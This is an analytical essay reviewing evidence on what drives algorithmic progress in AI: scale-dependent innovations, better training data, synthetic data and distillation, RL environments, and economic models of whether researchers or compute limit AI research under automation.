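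Even so, a modest correction can matter, because many estimates of r, the returns to research, are close to the threshold of 1. Replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers the continuous growth rate by about a quarter. The same reduction would cut r from 1.2, the value Davidson used in earlier work, to 0.9.

Davidson is also guessing how companies measure progress. The reply may well hold for the rumours of tenfold annual gains inside the labs, which Davidson suspects come from the first calculation. It applies much less to published estimates that cover a decade of models and several architectures. Companies could settle the matter by publishing the results of both calculations, as the essay recommends.

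### Five orders of magnitude

The main weakness of the evidence is that the experiments were far smaller than the training runs they are meant to explain. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017. The largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the lines have to be extended by five orders of magnitude to reach 10²². Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The models also predicted text very poorly. At a loss of 4.4, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1%.

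Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the scaling exponents. They held the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, that is 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, so the annual rate varies much less than the total. A harsher test, which changed the exponents without holding those losses fixed, gave total gains from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

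The statistical error on each exponent is only about 0.001, far smaller than the changes in these tests. A more serious risk is that the LSTMs were weaker than they could have been. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer LSTM based on a strong 2017 recipe and left out later variants. One layer beat two at every size they tested and also gave the steeper line. They also left out dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising examples. Removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

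But results from tiny networks don't show that one layer would still be best at 10²² FLOP, a scale at which nobody has trained an LSTM in this way. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that unusually good settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Researchers also long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made the difference very small.

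The one rough outside check is the Chicago group's estimate that the transformer's gain was between 20 and 50 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' lines give 77 at the somewhat smaller scale of 2017. Both estimates of the gain are large, but the lines may overstate it.

### What the experiments left out

Some of the omissions would make scale more important. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and found that the gain over dense models grows with compute. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token.

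To test the prediction, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The first did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

If the gain at 2023 scale was 7-fold instead of 2-fold, the total would rise from 3,360 to about 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. But labs in 2023 may not have had such a good design. The size of the effect is also unsettled, since Forethought cites another study that found a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones when it counts active parameters. If so, extra experts would mainly shift the line without making it steeper.

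The experiments also stop at innovations from 2023. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed more than a dozen later or untested methods in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, including Muon, which the commenter credited with about a twofold gain. An author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replied that the paper set out to explain progress up to 2023 and that later methods were outside its scope. That is a fair answer for the historical estimate, but it means the 88% can't be applied to 2026 models.

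A larger gap in this view is that it doesn't account for post-training. For two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, yet they became much more capable. According to the fitted slopes, tripling the compute increases a transformer's advantage over an LSTM by only a factor of 1.5. Scale-dependence in pre-training therefore can't explain much of the progress in that period.

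Scale could still matter in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and several studies have found that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. But according to Forethought, no study yet clearly shows how the compute-equivalent gain from post-training depends on compute.

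Ho thinks better data explains the recent progress more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total, because they considered the existing estimates too uncertain. The two explanations could overlap, since better data might make the scaling curve steeper.

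## The view that better training data explains most of the gains

For two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models improved a great deal even though their training runs weren't much larger. Their training data changed a lot over this period, while their architectures stayed largely the same. On the data view, the changes in data produced most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

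Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains come from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs vastly better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web pages that happened to contain some mathematics and code. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger collection that included huge amounts of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge thinks that a lab with unlimited data of the kind used for Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. The essay relies on experience in the field and gives no measurements.

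Anson Ho took up the argument in Epoch AI's newsletter because the progress between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, seemed hard to explain. Ho guesses that software became 10 times as efficient each year, which would make the difference between the two models about a million-fold. But DeepSeek-V3 is still a transformer, with mixture-of-experts layers and some changes to attention, and Ho doubts that these could account for a factor of a million.

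The puzzle comes partly from Ho's guess that recent progress has been tenfold a year. Ho isn't sure that progress was as fast in earlier years. At threefold a year, the difference would be about 700-fold, which is much easier to explain.

### Filtering and mixing

A crawl of the web contains spam, menus and garbled pages as well as useful text. To filter it, a lab can have a language model grade a sample of pages, train a small classifier to imitate the grades, and keep the pages the classifier scores highly. The lab also chooses the proportions of web text, books, code and other data.

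*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, attributes an eightfold gain per token to the filtering used to create FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. For a network of fixed size, compute is proportional to tokens, so this is also an eightfold saving in compute. The article also reports that OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2, matches Qwen3-32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens, though the two models differ in more than their data.

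Millidge proposed testing this view directly by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han have since run almost exactly this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small networks on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They scored the networks on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

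Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their figures suggest some overlap. Changing both together gave about 15-fold progress over six years (1.57-fold a year), whereas fully independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold.

This is the best evidence for the data view, but the largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. Small networks have little spare capacity, so filtering out bad text probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Strict filtering also leaves a lab with less text, and repeating that text dozens of times works worse than using a larger, less selective set. Some of the newer recipes' advantages appear only in large networks, and Patel and Han think the recipes' main value was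 to make very large training runs possible. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and data from human experts, so it probably understates data's contribution.

The value of a dataset also depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This is probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary English.

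That result helps explain another disputed case. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* took this as evidence of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that DeepMind's data contained about 20 times as much text from books as the Pile, the dataset used to train both open families. Byrnes couldn't rule out better methods at DeepMind, but the Pile's poor results in the later experiment make the data explanation more likely.

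### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. In 2023 Microsoft trained phi-1, a small programming model, on filtered code and on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. With 1.3 billion parameters and about 50 billion tokens of training (including repeats), it solved about half the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, solved about a third. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training phi-1 took less than 1/200 of the compute used for StarCoder. The comparison favours phi-1, though, because it specialised in Python and StarCoder covered more than 80 programming languages.

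A more recent method, BeyondWeb, uses a model to rewrite web pages in more useful forms. According to the Hugging Face article, this makes training 7.7 times faster.

In the classic version of distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to every possible token. These probabilities contain more information than the single right answer. DistilBERT, from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Ho counts this as a thirty- to fortyfold reduction in compute. That figure is slightly too high, because BERT would have needed less than its full training to reach 97% of its final performance.

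A bigger problem is that the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A lab that trained BERT only to make one DistilBERT would use 103% of BERT's compute. If it made ten such models from the same teacher, the average would be 13% per model.

Researchers often leave out the compute used to make synthetic data in the same way. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes training networks with 14 million to 600 million parameters, partly on paraphrases from a model with 1.7 billion. It leaves out the compute for paraphrasing because that step can happen outside the training loop. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 3.4 billion FLOP for the paraphrasing model. Training the largest network on that token takes 3.6 billion. If a lab used each paraphrase once, including the compute to generate it would roughly double the total compute per paraphrased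 token for the largest network and multiply it by about 40 for the smallest.

Whether to count such costs depends on what is being measured. The saving is real for a company that is catching up, because the teacher already exists, but not for the lab that paid for the teacher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher therefore calls it unprincipled to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up progress.

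Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. They reached this figure by removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips from the fall in prices. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for the gain. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump in efficiency, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that better teachers are enough to keep reducing the computing needed. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model with a new teacher might score as well as a 100-billion-parameter model with an old one.

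### Reinforcement-learning environments

A reinforcement-learning environment is a program in which a model practises a task. *Don't build an RL environment startup* explains that the environment tracks what the model's actions change and scores the result. In a copy of a food-delivery website, for example, the model tries to place an order, a program checks whether the right order went through, and training makes the successful actions more likely.

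RL environments make the effects of data and compute harder to separate. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, at 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in one training run, and $2,400 if the lab uses the task five times. Mechanize sells environments and argues that labs should pay more for good ones, but its basic point is reasonable. Labs waste compute when they train on bad tasks, and they still need that compute to get any benefit from good ones.

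Nobody seems to have published a compute-equivalent gain for environments alone. The nearest thing is an estimate for early reasoning models, which labs trained by reinforcement learning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg calculated it in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025):

1. They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from pre-training compute.
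3. They took the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and read off the compute that the curve says an ordinary model would need to match it.
4. They divided this by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI probably built o1.

The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, and around 10-fold on two mathematics benchmarks. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training these models.

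Users can switch off extended thinking in the Claude models, so it is also possible to roughly separate the gains from training and from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from each. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, and extended thinking multiplied that by 10 to 20. Much of the gain therefore comes with a higher cost every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, however, that the burden may not last, because the price of any given capability falls quickly.

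The estimate relies on few models, and it isn't certain which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It may also be too low, because the fitted curve already includes some improvement in pre-training between one GPT model and the next.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from data. Millidge counts reinforcement learning with checkable answers as one of the few major algorithmic advances, but adds that it depends on the datasets, and that it works partly because better-trained models now succeed often enough to learn from their successes. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes the opposite point, that the tasks would have been useless before researchers invented the method. Both are right, so dividing the gain between data and method wouldn't mean much.

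### What labs pay for data

Millidge estimated in August 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had yearly revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. The data increasingly comes from experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

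RL environments vary greatly in price. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, three hundred would cost $6 million, which is very little for OpenAI. Copies of business software such as Salesforce can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions.

The total is much larger. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) cites a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is about a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. More than 35 companies now sell environments. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) notes that nearly half of Scale AI's new model-training projects involved environments by February 2026.

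Labs probably wouldn't pay this much for better data if it didn't help. But their spending doesn't show how much it helps, for the same reason that research budgets don't show how much research helps.

### Test scores and general ability

Millidge compares the effect of better data to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. A child whose parents have drilled them for an exam will score higher than an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 probably still contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for it.

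If labs choose data to suit the tests, scores will exaggerate progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) objects that labs are building skills such as using a web browser or Excel into models one at a time, which wouldn't be necessary if the models learned as humans do. Forethought also thinks that what models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers poorly to other tasks.

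There is some evidence of broader gains. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on about 90% of the benchmarks they checked, though scores on creative writing and on guessing where a photo was taken hardly changed. But most benchmarks test tasks with clear right answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Ho concludes that the problem should lower estimates of progress slightly, because models do generalise to some extent, but nobody has measured how large the reduction should be.

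Another objection is that progress looks fast even without distilled models. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated progress at about 6 times a year when they excluded these models and about 5 times when they included them. If distillation explained most of the progress, excluding them should have made the estimate much lower. This result counts against the strongest version of the data view, but the test is weak because labs often don't say which models they distilled. Even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Most recent models also use some synthetic data, so there is no clean comparison group.

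### What should count as efficiency

Byrnes argues that estimates of "algorithmic progress" mix up improvements to the core learning algorithm with better data and new abilities. Apart from the transformer itself and the correction of the Kaplan recipe, Byrnes thinks the core algorithm has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. New abilities, such as handling images, don't simply make an old task more efficient.

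Engineering is another category, and its gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become congested and the figure drops to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. The lab could call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who has already counted the extra chips at 60% would be counting it twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of 4-fold progress a year includes gains of this kind, because that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Commenters pointed out that Amodei gave the figure only for the present.

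As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total, but the factors of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are not far from the 12 and 3.7 that Patel and Han measured.

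A commenter argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because a better algorithm produces it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself, and most people would credit the algorithm for its skill. By that standard, the data view is right mainly about the gains from filtering and human experts.

The choice of measure matters more than the labels. The 2024 study of language models measured how well they predicted standard collections of text. Byrnes points out that better training data improves such predictions only slightly, since a model trained on better textbooks is not much better at predicting ordinary articles. So better data probably explains little of that study's rate of about 3 times a year. It could explain much more of the later estimates, which use benchmarks and are mostly higher.

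### Whether data can keep improving

Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and a lab can gain only so much by selecting from a fixed stock. Forethought expects a similar limit for expert data. So far, labs have mostly extracted knowledge that people already had. Once the data is as good as the best human work, AI systems will have to produce something better, which takes compute, for instance to think for much longer about each example. Forethought adds that data in many areas has already been approaching this level. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the limit may have little effect.

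Millidge sees signs that algorithms in the narrow sense, such as Muon and DeepSeek's latent attention, are starting to contribute more again. If the easy gains from data run out, progress may depend more on such algorithms.

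## Whether researchers or computing power limit new ideas

Research on AI algorithms takes both people and chips. Suppose a lab gets ten times as much research labour, perhaps because AI systems start doing the work, but no more chips for experiments. Its algorithms might improve several times as fast if good ideas are scarce, but hardly any faster if the lab already has more ideas than it can test. Most published guesses imply a speed-up of 2 to 5 times, but there is little evidence for them.

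### Two formulas for labour and compute

Economists use a formula to combine labour and compute into a single research input, the R in the idea production function. The simpler of the two standard formulas is Cobb-Douglas:

R = L^a × K^(1−a)

L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If a lab's labour and compute both rise tenfold, R rises tenfold. If only labour rises tenfold, R rises by a factor of 10^a. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, progress speeds up by the same factor as R, at least at first.

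The other formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a lab that minimises its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where σ is 1.

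Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, so researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully or running only the most promising ones. They are complements if σ is below 1, which could happen if every idea eventually needs a large and expensive test.

With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
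|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

When labour and compute are complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and R approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K. If σ is 0.5 and a is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) × K, or 2K. A lab with these values gets most of the possible benefit from its first tenfold increase in labour and little from the next.

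The table's results for elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 2.58 differ by a factor of only 2.5 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 18 with a hundred times. Modest speed-ups are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if AI did all the research.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter", the elasticity of substitution (σ), for AI research. Epoch AI looked instead to the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. For example, the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated that σ is about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, that value would cap the speed-up in AI research at about fivefold. The comparison is loose, though, because factory machines make products while experiments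 produce information.

### Greenblatt's exponents

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas. An appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives this formula:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would make progress about 5 and 2 times as fast, respectively. The formula is meant for increases of less than 30-fold, because complementarity between labour and compute might matter more beyond that.

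Overall AI progress would speed up less than progress in algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which extra researchers don't affect. If algorithmic progress became 3.5 times as fast, overall progress would therefore be about 2.7 times as fast (2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3).

In this formula, ten times the labour means the same staff doing everything, including meetings, ten times as fast. Greenblatt considers a tenfold increase in headcount much less useful, and a lab with ten times the staff would have more duplicated work and more people to coordinate.

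Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) guesses that a lab's overall R&D would go twice as fast if its researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. That also implies an exponent of 0.55 (3.5^0.55 = 2.0). Since both figures are guesses, their agreement isn't strong evidence.

Another way to estimate the exponents is to look at research budgets. If a lab divides its money well, the last dollar it spends on researchers buys as much progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, each exponent then equals that input's share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59–75% of research spending and use two thirds. That leaves an exponent of one third for labour, so ten times the labour would speed up progress only 2.2-fold.

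The two approaches may be compatible. Spending more on payroll adds researchers but doesn't make them think faster, so an exponent estimated from budgets should be lower than Greenblatt's. Labs may also divide their money badly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that their spending shares would still be informative in that case, because they show what a lab believes about its inputs.

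The exponent strongly affects whether a software intelligence explosion, in which labour grows but the number of chips doesn't, is possible. Under Cobb-Douglas, r, the returns to research, has to exceed 1 after being multiplied by labour's exponent. The central estimate of r for language models, 1.9, falls to 0.6 with an exponent of one third and to 1.05 with Greenblatt's 0.55. If labour and compute are complements, more labour eventually stops helping. An explosion would then require each percentage improvement to get easier as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

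This correction could be too large, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which lets the same chips run more experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute of the lab's best model in the same proportion. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the lab can't run any more of them than before.

### What labs' spending shows

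Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to measure σ. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations of one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and they measured how strongly the labs responded:

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

Here w is average pay and p is the price of computing. If labs raise compute per employee by a larger percentage than w/p rises, σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu allowed for permanent differences between the companies and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

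They then tried a second version, because a lab with larger models may need larger experiments. It replaces experiment compute with the number of experiments the lab can run near the size of its best models:

E = x × K / T

T is the compute the lab uses to train its models, and x adjusts for how much researchers can learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

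The versions disagree because a fixed amount of computing has become cheaper while a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, but the largest language models use 5 times as much, so an experiment at 1% of full size costs about 3.3 times as much each year. Researchers' pay has risen much more slowly. Meanwhile, labs have spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests that labour and computing are substitutes if labs were buying more of something that was getting cheaper, but complements if they had to spend more because each useful experiment was getting more expensive.

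Neither estimate is very reliable. The first falls to 1.49 (with a standard error of 0.67) when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though not significantly.

The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but this stability may come from how Whitfill and Wu constructed the data. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the equation, which is much of the reason σ comes out near zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time.

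The ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Later estimates suggest that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year went to things other than final training runs, so a third is probably far too low. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect either estimate of σ if it was constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it was. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

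### Ideas that fail at larger scale

The choice between the two versions depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. Researchers often say that ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Some give no gain at scale, and others do harm when combined with a lab's existing methods. Sholto Douglas, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, alluded to this problem in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Labs therefore retest promising ideas at increasing sizes before using them in a final training run.

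Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, described its job to Air Street Press in *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". Part of that job is to reduce uncertainty before the company commits its chips.

This testimony is credible, since labs wouldn't pay for larger tests if small ones were enough. But it doesn't show how often ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones, and there seems to be no published count. Some methods, such as Muon, carry over well, but well-known methods are a biased sample because people rarely write about failures.

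More labour might also make small experiments more useful. Whitfill and Wu treat x, the benefit from extrapolating from small experiments to large ones, as fixed. If AI systems became better than human researchers at this extrapolation, x would rise and the same chips could test more ideas.

### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from statistics on past progress. They propose two experiments on compute. The first would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve algorithms. The second would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If most do, labs can do much of their research with small runs.

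They don't expect these experiments to end the debate. Testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which very few organisations can afford. A commenter on the essay doubted that the results would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing the relevant jobs, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples.

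*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since tested part of the question by holding compute fixed and changing the researcher. Each researcher, human or AI, had 40 hours on one H100 chip to solve a problem such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The researchers only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same Claude model wrote all the code, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the outcome.

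Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. They compared how much compute each AI model and the experts needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The experts could match the final result of OpenAI's o1, from 2024, with about 7% of the compute it used. On these tasks, then, better judgement can replace a lot of compute.

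The evidence that more thinking makes research more efficient is weaker. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens before starting another experiment, unless the current one finished first. The model planned more carefully, wrote down predictions and listed reasons to stop an experiment early. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53%.

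Researchers can save compute by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

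These results come from tasks where experiments are small and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. The supposed shortage of compute affects experiments near the size of the best models, which need more than one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that compute efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023. Reaching a known result with fewer experiments is easier than going beyond it. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature.

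### A million researchers at once

A lab with plenty of chips could still struggle to use a million AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Standard formulas such as Cobb-Douglas have no such limit, so under them enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell (2026) develops this objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second factory can double output by making the same product, but a second research team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if a lab can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

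Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, identifies two obstacles in AI research:

1. Some steps have to wait for others. If each experiment takes three days and depends on the last result, a team can do only about 120 rounds in a year. More chips allow more experiments in each round, but they don't shorten the sequence.
2. Researchers have to coordinate. They need different plans, they need to learn from one another's results, and someone has to fit the results together.

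At any moment, these obstacles limit how much research a lab can usefully do in parallel, but better "parallelization technology" can raise the limit. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves after AI takes over research. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models hold. If it lags behind that number but still improves faster than the algorithms, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves more slowly than the algorithms, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

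AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies of one model can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately, which could produce a large one-time gain. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

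Trammell's argument shows that a ceiling must exist, but not how high it is. It could be far above anything a lab will reach in the next few years. To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same fixed time to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

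### The result that would settle it

The most informative experiment would combine these proposals. A lab could randomly give some teams 10 or 100 times as much AI labour as others but the same compute for experiments, and give a third group more of both. After a fixed period, it would test each team's best ideas in a much larger training run and compare their compute-equivalent gains.

If a hundredfold increase in labour alone made progress about ten times as fast, something like a Cobb-Douglas production function would fit, and a shortage of chips would slow an explosion without necessarily preventing one. If the speed-up levelled off at two to four times, labour and compute would be complements. The teams with more of both would test Trammell's limit. If they had 100 times the labour and compute but progressed only 15 times as fast, the obstacle would be dividing and combining the work.

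Smaller tests would be much less informative. With equal weights, doubling the labour gives a speed-up of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1 (Cobb-Douglas) and 1.47 if σ is 2.58. Researchers could hardly distinguish these cases by surveying research managers about a hypothetical doubling of staff, since few managers could judge their own progress to within 10%.

The lab would also have to count the chips that run the AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Without new chips, a lab has to take some of that computing power away from experiments.

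## Whether AI is now speeding up its own research

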